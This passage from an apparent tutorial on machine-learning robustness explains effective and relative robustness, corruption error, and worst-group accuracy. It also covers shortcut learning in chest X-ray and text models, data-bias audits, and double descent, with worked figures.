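Suppose the reference models follow the line logit(shifted) = 0.9 × logit(original) − 1.0. The logit of 0.90 is 2.197, and 0.9 × 2.197 − 1.0 is 0.977. Converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.977)), or 72.7%. The model scored 76%, so its effective robustness is +3.3 points. That would be a good result, because the highest value that Taori and colleagues highlight among the more accurate models is 2.1 points for shifts between image collections.

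A treatment can raise ρ and still make a model worse, by lowering acc₁ so far that the expected figure falls faster than acc₂. *Relative robustness* catches this. If f′ is the model f after the treatment, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Taori and colleagues found that effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. They tested adversarially robust models, which are trained on images altered to fool them, and counted a model as wrong if it failed on any frame close to a chosen frame in a video. On one set of videos, these models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. On average, they did better than expected for their accuracy, but worse than the same networks without adversarial training.

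Which model is best can depend on the score used. Models A and B below have the accuracies that Taori and colleagues use to introduce the problem. Model C is invented, and the expected figures come from the line above.

| Model | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop (points) | Ratio | Expected | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 76% | 14 | 0.84 | 72.7% | +3.3 |
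| B | 80% | 75% | 5 | 0.94 | 56.2% | +18.8 |
| C | 95% | 83% | 12 | 0.87 | 83.9% | −0.9 |

Model C beats A on shifted accuracy, drop and ratio, but A has the higher effective robustness. Model B has the best drop, ratio and effective robustness, but gets the fewest shifted images right. As with models P and Q earlier, a buyer should choose by shifted accuracy. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps under shift beyond making the model more accurate in general.

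### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C has its own score. Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network, because some corruptions are harder than others:

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7.

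Much of that improvement comes from ResNet-50's higher accuracy on clean images, where its error was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. The *relative mCE* removes this advantage by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing. If a corruption raised AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 61.4%, the ordinary ratio would be 61.4 / 80, or 77%, but the relative one would be (61.4 − 23.9) / (80 − 43.5), or 103%. ResNet-50 would still make fewer errors than AlexNet, but the corruption would reduce its accuracy slightly more. The actual results followed this pattern, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness to corruption had barely changed between the two generations of network.

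Published ImageNet-C figures are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports a plain average error beside the mCE and warns that image preparation has varied slightly between papers. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports mean accuracy over 19 corruptions instead of 15, without dividing by AlexNet's error.

### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

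To catch failures that an average hides, developers can score each group separately. A *group* is a subset of examples defined by the label together with another attribute, so *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) writes it as a pair g = (a, y). *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of P( f(x) = y | g )

The usual example is Waterbirds, a data set that accompanied *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its makers combined pictures of birds from one collection with backgrounds from another, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes. The model has to say whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. In training, the background nearly always matches:

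| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

These add up to the 4,795 training images that *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists. On this mix, a model that misclassified only the 56 waterbirds on land would score 98.8% on average and 0% on its worst group. A model that classified images by background alone would score 95% on average.

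Real models do better than that on the rare groups, but the gap is large. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a model trained with ERM scored 98.1% with the groups weighted as in training, 88.1% with all four weighted equally, and 70.7% on the worst group. Other papers report lower figures for ERM, with 60% on the minority groups in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* and 57.3% on the worst group in Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026). Kumar raised the latter to 80.8% by rebalancing the training data without group labels, and to 85.8% with them. Because the baselines differ by as much as 13 points, a method's gain over the baseline in the same paper is a safer measure than its final score.

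The reliability of worst-group accuracy also depends on choosing the right groups and on the makeup of each group staying the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group, and the score of one method that had done very well on the original data fell by about 34.7%.

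### Sample size and the decision

Small groups give noisy scores. If a model gets 80 out of 100 test images right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly lie between 72% and 88%. Taking the minimum over groups also makes the score too low on average, because it tends to select a group that scored low by chance. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups, tested on 100 images from each, will have a worst-group score of about 76% on average.

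The noise matters even more if developers use the score to choose between models. In most of the data sets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each minority group had only two examples. A model that guesses between two classes gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so a search over many settings is likely to find one that succeeds by chance. The study's validation scores significantly overestimated test performance and were sometimes highest for the wrong settings.

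The X-ray developers promised that sensitivity would fall by at most 3 points on each scanner. Suppose they observe 92% on the reference scanner and 91% on scanner A. With n pneumonia patients per scanner, the standard error of the difference is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.91 × 0.09) / n). If n is 300, the one-sided upper 95% confidence limit on the loss is 4.7 points, so the test neither establishes nor refutes the claim, even though the observed loss is only 1 point. The limit falls to 3 points at about 1,050 patients per scanner. Sensitivity is measured only on patients with pneumonia, so if 5% of X-rays show pneumonia, the developers need about 21,000 X-rays from each scanner.

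The decision rule should therefore have three outcomes. The claim passes if the upper limit is within the tolerance on every scanner, and it fails if the lower limit exceeds the tolerance on any scanner. Otherwise the developers need more data. They should also repeat the test on models trained with other seeds if they plan to retrain before release.

### Does in-distribution accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

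Collecting 21,000 X-rays per scanner is expensive, and a well-known result suggests it might be unnecessary. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy under shift. The points often fell almost exactly on a line. The fit had an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 on the FMoW satellite images. Changing the architecture, the settings, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise notes that more data from the same distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged.

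Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the inputs be normally distributed around y·μ with spread σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift change μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and β is just a constant, and change σ to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

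Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

When the dimension d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Without that term, the equation is a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to about 82%.

The argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to θ. An attacker who knows the model can choose Δ to make the model fail, and extra training data from elsewhere may contain information about Δ that lifts a model above the line. The fit also depends on the covariance of the noise. With ordinary Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, R² was 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

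They also found that on Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Effective robustness means little on such data because there is no linear trend between the two accuracies to measure it from. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that more accurate models do worse under shift.

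More recently, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned the cases where the line does hold, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained up to 4,200 models per data set and recorded which shifted examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of these examples on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy. They checked each subset on models not used in the search. The last column below gives the size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

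| Data set | Task | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (WILDS) | Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (WILDS) | Tumours | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | Objects, four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 (WILDS) | Tumours | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
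| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | Objects, four artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was +0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes this result by saying that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

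The controls partly address the concern that a search designed to find negative correlations will find them. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the reversed subsets are not just the hard cases. The correlation was also negative, though its strength differed, when the models used to find the subset and those used to check it came from different families of architecture. But a negative correlation alone doesn't show how much accuracy could be lost. It is also hard to say who is in the subset. For the X-rays, the clearest clinical difference that Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate is in a finding labelled "Pleural Other", with a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall, which would not help a radiologist much. The preprint calls the positive correlation "often" an artefact of aggregation, whereas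 the published abstract claims only that it can be one.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the choice of test sets. Suppose a model recognises cows by the grass around them, an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, the model will do well on both sets, and its scores will not reveal that it relies on the grass. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes such reliance, and the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the line, which suggests that these data sets cannot test for spurious correlations.

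The line is a fairly good guide to average accuracy if the shift preserves the correlations the models rely on, but a developer can rarely know that in advance. To find out, the developer of the X-ray classifier would have to test it group by group on labelled images from the new scanners, and the line was supposed to make that test unnecessary.

### Measures that need no labels

Unlabelled images from a new scanner are much easier to get than labelled ones, so several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from unlabelled images alone. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures agreement, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer. When accuracy on the shifted data is linearly related to accuracy on the original data, agreement tends to follow nearly the same line, so researchers can fit the line without labels and use it to estimate shifted accuracy. *ODP-Bench*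 (2025) compared methods that predict shifted performance and found that they fail on subpopulation shifts where an attribute is strongly correlated with the label, as the background is in Waterbirds. The failure disappeared when it instead split PACS by class, which involves no such correlation, so these predictions are least reliable for developers who are worried about spurious correlations.

Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that accuracy measures generalisation, and that using it to measure robustness has no theoretical justification. They propose *posterior agreement* instead, which extends an existing theory of model validation to covariate shift. Roughly, it measures how much the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers still overlap after the data have shifted. Suppose two models both keep the right label on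 a blurred image, but one model's probability for that label falls from 0.95 to 0.55 while the other's stays at 0.95. Both models are equally accurate on this image, but a measure based on the probabilities can distinguish them. Carvalho and colleagues report that, in tests on adversarial attacks and shifts between domains, posterior agreement discriminated between models better than accuracy-based scores did.

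This fits Freiesleben and Grote's view that robustness is a separate property from generalisation, and it could give early warning of a model close to failing. But the program that answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray is also consistent across all five scanners, and under concept shift a model's answers should change. Posterior agreement could add to the X-ray developers' evidence of stability, but they would still need labelled images to show that the classifier meets its performance floor.

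## How to find bias in the training data

A stress test can show that the X-ray classifier loses sensitivity on scanner D, but not why. Data bias is a sensible cause to check first because developers can look for much of it before training a model.

### How bias gets into a data set

*Selection bias* means that some cases are more likely than others to enter the data. One popular collection of covid-19 X-rays took most of its images from figures in scientific publications. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) notes that these may show the disease more clearly than a typical patient's X-ray does. A mismatch in age, severity or setting between the patients in the data and those the model will serve is a sign of selection bias. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines the individual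 form of selection bias the same way as covariate shift, with p(y|x) unchanged. Hospital data may not fit this definition exactly. Doctors often order X-rays because of symptoms that the image doesn't show, so the same image can carry a higher probability of disease in a hospital archive than in a screening programme.

*Measurement bias* occurs when a device consistently distorts its readings. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme example at Mount Sinai, an American hospital system. Its emergency department and wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air looked white. Measurement bias may be present if average brightness differs between devices for comparable patients, or if a model can identify the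 device from the image.

*Labelling bias* occurs when the recorded labels are wrong in a consistent direction. Zech's team used software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. For Mount Sinai, the software counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than the one applied at the other two hospital systems in the study. Signs of labelling bias include a large difference in disease rates between sources with similar patients, and a second reader whose corrections mostly go the same way.

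*Missing groups* are people or situations that the data barely cover. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) gives the example of a survey that bypasses low-income neighbourhoods. A table of labels against attributes will show the gap as an empty or nearly empty cell, like the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, but only if the table has a column for the attribute.

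*Long-tailed* data contain a few very common classes and many rare ones. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that this imbalance may reflect how often things occur, so a long-tailed data set can match its population perfectly and contain no data bias in the strict sense. ERM still handles such data badly because it minimises the average loss. Among the 112,120 X-rays that Zech and colleagues took from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), only 227 had the label "hernia". A model that missed every one of them would lose 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The problem shows up as an error rate that rises as the number of training examples per class falls.

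### Misstated populations and harmed people

Ben Braiek and Khomh separate *erroneous bias*, a systematic error such as an unrepresentative sample, from *discriminatory bias*, where a model treats a group unfairly or performs worse for it. A survey that skips low-income neighbourhoods is an example of both, because it misrepresents the population and a model trained on it will probably perform worst for the people it left out.

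Either can also occur without the other. An archive with images from only one brand of scanner misrepresents the range of images a model will be used on, but the resulting errors may affect patients of every kind. Conversely, an accurate record can lead to harm. Meyer and colleagues describe lenders who turned down certain applicants because of discrimination. A complete archive of those decisions would be accurate, but a model trained to imitate them would keep rejecting the same sort of people. The labels are correct if the task is to predict what a lender will decide, but biased if it is to predict who deserves a loan.

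*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) cites chest X-ray systems whose sensitivity differed between patients of different sex, age, race or type of insurance, and a racially biased risk score that helps to decide who receives healthcare resources in the United States. Comparing the data with the population would not necessarily reveal either problem, so developers also have to compare errors between groups. Article 10 of the AI Act likewise covers both representative data and harmful biases.

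### Why ERM adopts a spurious feature

Take a model that has to tell two equally common animals apart. The animal's shape agrees with the label in 90% of the training images, and the background agrees in 95%. Suppose also that the two are independent given the label, so that a misleading shape makes a misleading background neither more nor less likely. The training images then divide as follows:

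| | Background agrees with label | Background misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Shape misleads | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Because of the independence, each feature contributes its own log-odds to the prediction:

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

When shape and background point to the same animal, the best predictor for this distribution chooses that animal. When they conflict, the log-odds favor the background by about 0.75, which corresponds to a 68% probability that the background is right (from the table, 9.5 / (9.5 + 4.5) = 0.68). The best predictor therefore always follows the background and is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for shape alone. On 10,000 training images, that is about 500 errors instead of 1,000, so ERM favors the background, and more images from the same places would make this result more certain.

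In a setting where the background has no connection with the animal, the best i.i.d. predictor drops to 50%, while a predictor that uses only shape still scores 90%. The i.i.d. predictor was 5 points ahead on the held-out test, but here it is 40 points behind.

Nothing went wrong in the training, and the background rule is still better wherever the background agrees with the label more than 90% of the time. Whether the correlation counts as spurious depends on which domain the robustness claim covers.

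The calculation is for an ideal learner, and real networks may do worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a *simplicity bias* in neural networks, which tend to use features that are easy to fit, such as textures and watermarks. A network might therefore use the background even if shape were slightly more reliable. If the two were equally reliable, the training data would not determine which one the network uses, and the pipeline would be underspecified.

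### Three medical cases

Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia models would work at hospitals they were not trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays, with 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and tested each model on patients who were not in its training data. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

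| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospital systems. The pooled result was higher because the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others, so a model could do well on the pooled set by giving every Mount Sinai image a high score. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, which is higher than any model's AUC within a single hospital system. Like the background in the animal example, the hospital predicted the label better than the feature the model was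 supposed to use.

A separate network identified the source hospital for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, but it didn't need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

None of this proves that the pneumonia models used a patient's hospital to make predictions, so the researchers tested it with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. The sets differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two sources. When 5% of patients in each half had pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled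 test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused the model to rely on the hospital.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia. (The 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.) The model trained on both sources had a higher AUC in Indiana than either single-source model, though the difference may be chance. Its fall from 0.931 on the internal test to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore not evidence that pooling the data harmed it. Pooling did clearly inflate the internal test score.

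The covid-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues studied had even worse data. Several research groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave's team rebuilt such a data set from 408 positive X-rays in the collection of published figures and the same 112,120 NIH X-rays, all negative. Their models did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images and tested on the first data set failed similarly, even though the Valencia images all came from one region.

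Simpler models showed the same gap, so network size was probably not the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19, so a difference in what the labels meant probably didn't explain it either. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative X-rays, the predictions moved toward the marker's usual class, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of covid-19.

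Even a good score on the Valencia data would not have shown that the models were free of shortcuts. The same differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both data sets, so a model could use them as a shortcut in both.

In the third case, the shortcut was the violet ink that doctors often use to mark suspicious skin lesions. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device for the European market. They used three sets of images, with 130 moles or melanomas in each set. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019) reports that the ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, causing more false alarms. Ben Braiek and Khomh explain that ink predicts cancer in training images because doctors mark the lesions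 that worry them. This is probably right, but testing a finished product shows only that ink affects the scores, not how the network came to depend on it. A detector that relies on ink might also miss unmarked melanomas, so it is worth checking for that error too.

### Word patterns in text

Shortcuts are just as common outside medicine. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI, then looked for shortcuts in both models. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences probably found negation an easy way to contradict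 something.

Ravuru and Srivastava found ten such patterns, including several forms of word overlap between the sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. On HANS, a test set where word overlap is misleading and guessing would score 50%, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa about 74%. So two models trained on the same biased data can differ considerably in how much of the bias they learn.

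The researchers also searched RewardBench2, a 2025 collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. In one part, length and formatting were the main signs that an answer had been rejected. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the preference with an odds ratio of 161. The researchers had no model to test here, and the refusal pattern might not be spurious, since a refusal may be the correct reply to a dangerous request.

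### How to audit the data

Developers can begin the audit before training by comparing the data with the population named in the robustness claim. At Mount Sinai, about 80% of the X-rays with a recorded type were portable scans, mostly of patients on the wards, and the average age was 63. In Indiana, all the images came from outpatients, with an average age of 50. Developers building a model for outpatient clinics could have seen from these figures alone that the Mount Sinai data were a poor match. For large collections, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers a free tool, AutoQC, that summarises the images and suggests which ones a person should review. Developers can compare only what the datasets report, though. The NIH doesn't report its share of outpatients, and the Indiana data give the patient's sex for only 1,122 of 3,807 images.

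Once there is a model, the next step is to split its errors by label and attribute, as in a stratified stress test. Zech and colleagues discuss the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, and tubes appear in many of the positive NIH images, so a model may learn to detect tubes. Comparing its sensitivity on patients with and without a tube would expose this. Testing at another hospital might not, because doctors there use tubes too. Such a model could miss the condition in untreated emergency patients, who most need the diagnosis. Like any stratified test, this comparison requires a record of the attribute, in this case which images show a tube.

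Developers should then check whether the source or background predicts the label without the feature of interest. The simplest check is to rank the examples by the average label in their source, which is how Zech's team arrived at 0.861. Training a network to recognise the source shows whether it can be identified from the images. Developers can also test a single suspected property, as *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does with models that respond only to an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a model's AUC for covid-19 differs significantly from 0.5, the data contain that shortcut. The study found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public data set assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three data sets curated by medical professionals. These tests can rule out only the properties they cover, and finding a shortcut in the data does not show that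 a given model uses it.

Developers can find out what a model uses, without guessing in advance, by clustering explanations of its predictions. *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy) starts with a heatmap for each image, showing how much each region contributed to the prediction. It then groups similar heatmaps, and a person inspects the groups. If the model recognises most horses by their bodies but some by a copyright tag in the corner, the second set of heatmaps should form its own cluster. The clusters can also serve as group labels when nobody has recorded any. However, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance, where the cluster of interest may contain only a handful of images. Heatmaps also seem poorly suited to cues with no particular location, such as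 the hospital signal in Zech's images, which a heatmap would not have isolated because most regions contained it.

The last step is to change the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes. DeGrave's team did this by hand with the left-right markers, and Ravuru and Srivastava automate it for text:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
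2. Fisher's exact test, a standard test of association, checks whether each pattern goes with a label more often than chance would explain. The procedure corrects for the number of patterns tested, and a pattern survives only if the association holds again on separate data.
3. The procedure looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different true label. If the classifier still tends to predict the associated label there, the pattern goes on to the next stage.
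4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The procedure compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A significant fall beyond a set minimum counts as evidence that the classifier uses the pattern.

The later stages matter because a strong correlation in the data does not reliably show what a model relies on. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01. On two collections of film reviews, the statistical stage selected words that correlated strongly with the rating, but the edits showed no reliance on any of the 13 words the researchers could test. They had expected this, because words that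 express an opinion are part of what the task measures.

In a check of 100 accepted edits, six did not preserve the correct label. Errors at that rate could lower the average probability by up to 6 percentage points even in a classifier that used no shortcut. The minimum effect for MNLI was only 3 points, so the larger effects are more trustworthy. When patterns occur together, the procedure removes them in a single edit, which can overstate the effect of each. It also can't find anything that a line of code can't express, such as a writer's style or the topic.

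The biggest gap in the audit is an attribute that nobody recorded or thought of. The comparison, the error table and the interventions all miss it, because each requires someone to choose which attribute to check. Clustering may reveal it, but not reliably. Zech's team learned of the inverted colours at Mount Sinai only by looking through the images, after a network had already separated ward patients from emergency patients with 100% accuracy. Looking through the data is therefore probably necessary, preferably with somebody who knows how the hospital collected them.

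### Would a prediction survive the bias?

Sometimes developers suspect a bias but can't tell which records it affected. Meyer and colleagues ask whether the bias could have changed a particular prediction. Their *bias model* B turns the training set T into B(T), the set of all data sets that might have existed without the bias. A learning algorithm is robust on an input x if it would give x the same label after training on any data set in B(T). This is a robustness claim in which the target is one prediction, the modifier is the training data, the domain is B(T) and the tolerance is zero.

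A bias model can allow for up to m missing records, up to l wrong labels or up to k records that should not be there. Developers can combine these and restrict each to a group. For example, they can assume that up to 1% of the women in a data set wrongly received a negative evaluation. With 1,000 women, this gives more than 10²³ possible data sets, far too many to train a model on each.

Meyer and colleagues run the learning algorithm on all possible corrected versions of the training data at once, replacing each number in the calculation with an interval. Their method covers decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. In their example, nine people applied for a job, and the tree splits applicants by whether their test score is above 3. Employers accepted four of the five people who scored higher, a share of 0.8, so the tree accepts a new applicant with a score of 7.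 Suppose at most one Black applicant was wrongly rejected. The true share above the cut-off is then between 0.8 and 1. The whole interval is above one half, so the prediction is certified because the new applicant would be accepted either way. If two of the four acceptances might have been mistakes, the share could be as low as 0.4, and the prediction could not be certified.

For missing records, suppose that c of the n people on a branch have a given label and up to m others are absent. The share with that label then lies between

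c / (n + m) and (c + m) / (n + m)

If four out of five people were accepted, adding three missing people could lower the share to 4/8, which is no longer a majority. If 400 out of 500 were accepted, adding three could lower it only to 79.5%. The full method also accounts for how the bias could change which question the tree uses.

A failed proof is inconclusive, because the intervals can be wider than the true range of outcomes. A successful proof shows that the assumed bias would not change the prediction, but the prediction could still be wrong, and the data can't confirm that the assumed limit on the bias was high enough. The X-ray developers could not use this method on their neural network. For models the method does cover, Meyer and colleagues found that in some data sets they could prove predictions stable for a larger share of one demographic group than of another, so the same amount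 of bias may make some people's predictions less stable.

The method can help somewhat with attributes that nobody recorded, because users can set a limit on wrong labels across the whole data set without knowing who was affected. However, such a limit allows many more possible data sets, so the method can certify fewer predictions.

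## How to judge the effect of model complexity

BERT and RoBERTa learned different amounts of bias from the same sentence pairs, so the data can't fully explain the bias. Model size may also contribute. A larger network can fit more accidental patterns in its training set, but whether shrinking a fragile classifier makes it more robust depends a great deal on how developers train it.

### Double descent

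*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes the older expectation that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models get larger. In this view, a very small model misses the real pattern and a very large one also fits chance patterns, so test error is lowest somewhere in between.

Belkin and colleagues then extended the plot to much larger models. The horizontal axis shows the number of parameters, and the vertical axis shows test error, the average loss on held-out examples. In one experiment, they trained a model on 10,000 handwritten digits. The model used random features, which are fixed random functions of the pixels, and training adjusted only the weight on each feature. Test error followed the U at first, then peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit every training example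 exactly. This point is called the *interpolation threshold*. Beyond it, test error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. This pattern is called *double descent*.

At the threshold, the model can fit all the examples in essentially one way, which requires bending sharply to pass through any noisy ones. An overparameterised model can fit them in many ways, and the training procedure in this experiment found the one with the smallest weights. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten points on a graph. A curve made from 40 random features and one made from 4,000 both pass through every point, but the larger model's curve is smoother, and the overall size of its weights is about 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

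*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in modern networks. Test error tends to peak when the size of the training set is close to the *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that the training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so the peak depends on training time as well as the parameter count. Adding data moves the peak towards larger models, and in a translation experiment some models did worse with 4.5 times as many training sentences. The peak was most pronounced when some training labels were wrong.

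Many developers will never see this peak. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* says that it appears when developers use neither early stopping (ending training before the model fits all its training data) nor regularisation (penalising complexity, such as large weights). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show double descent, possibly because of these techniques. Parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), larger models in the second descent can be more compressible than smaller ones, and even linear models show double descent.

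None of this shows that a very large model is robust, because the test examples in these plots come from the training distribution. In the earlier example with two animals, a larger model whose held-out accuracy approaches 95% may just be following the background rule more closely. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for ERM between test loss and dependence on the spurious feature, so using the feature can improve in-distribution performance.

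### How size can increase reliance on a spurious feature

Suppose the background misleads in 50 of 1,000 of those animal images, and the shape in 100. A model too small to memorise exceptions will make some errors whichever rule it follows. A large model can get all 1,000 right by following one rule and memorising its exceptions, so it must memorise 50 images if it uses the background and 100 if it uses the shape. If training favours the solution with less memorisation, the large model will use the background.

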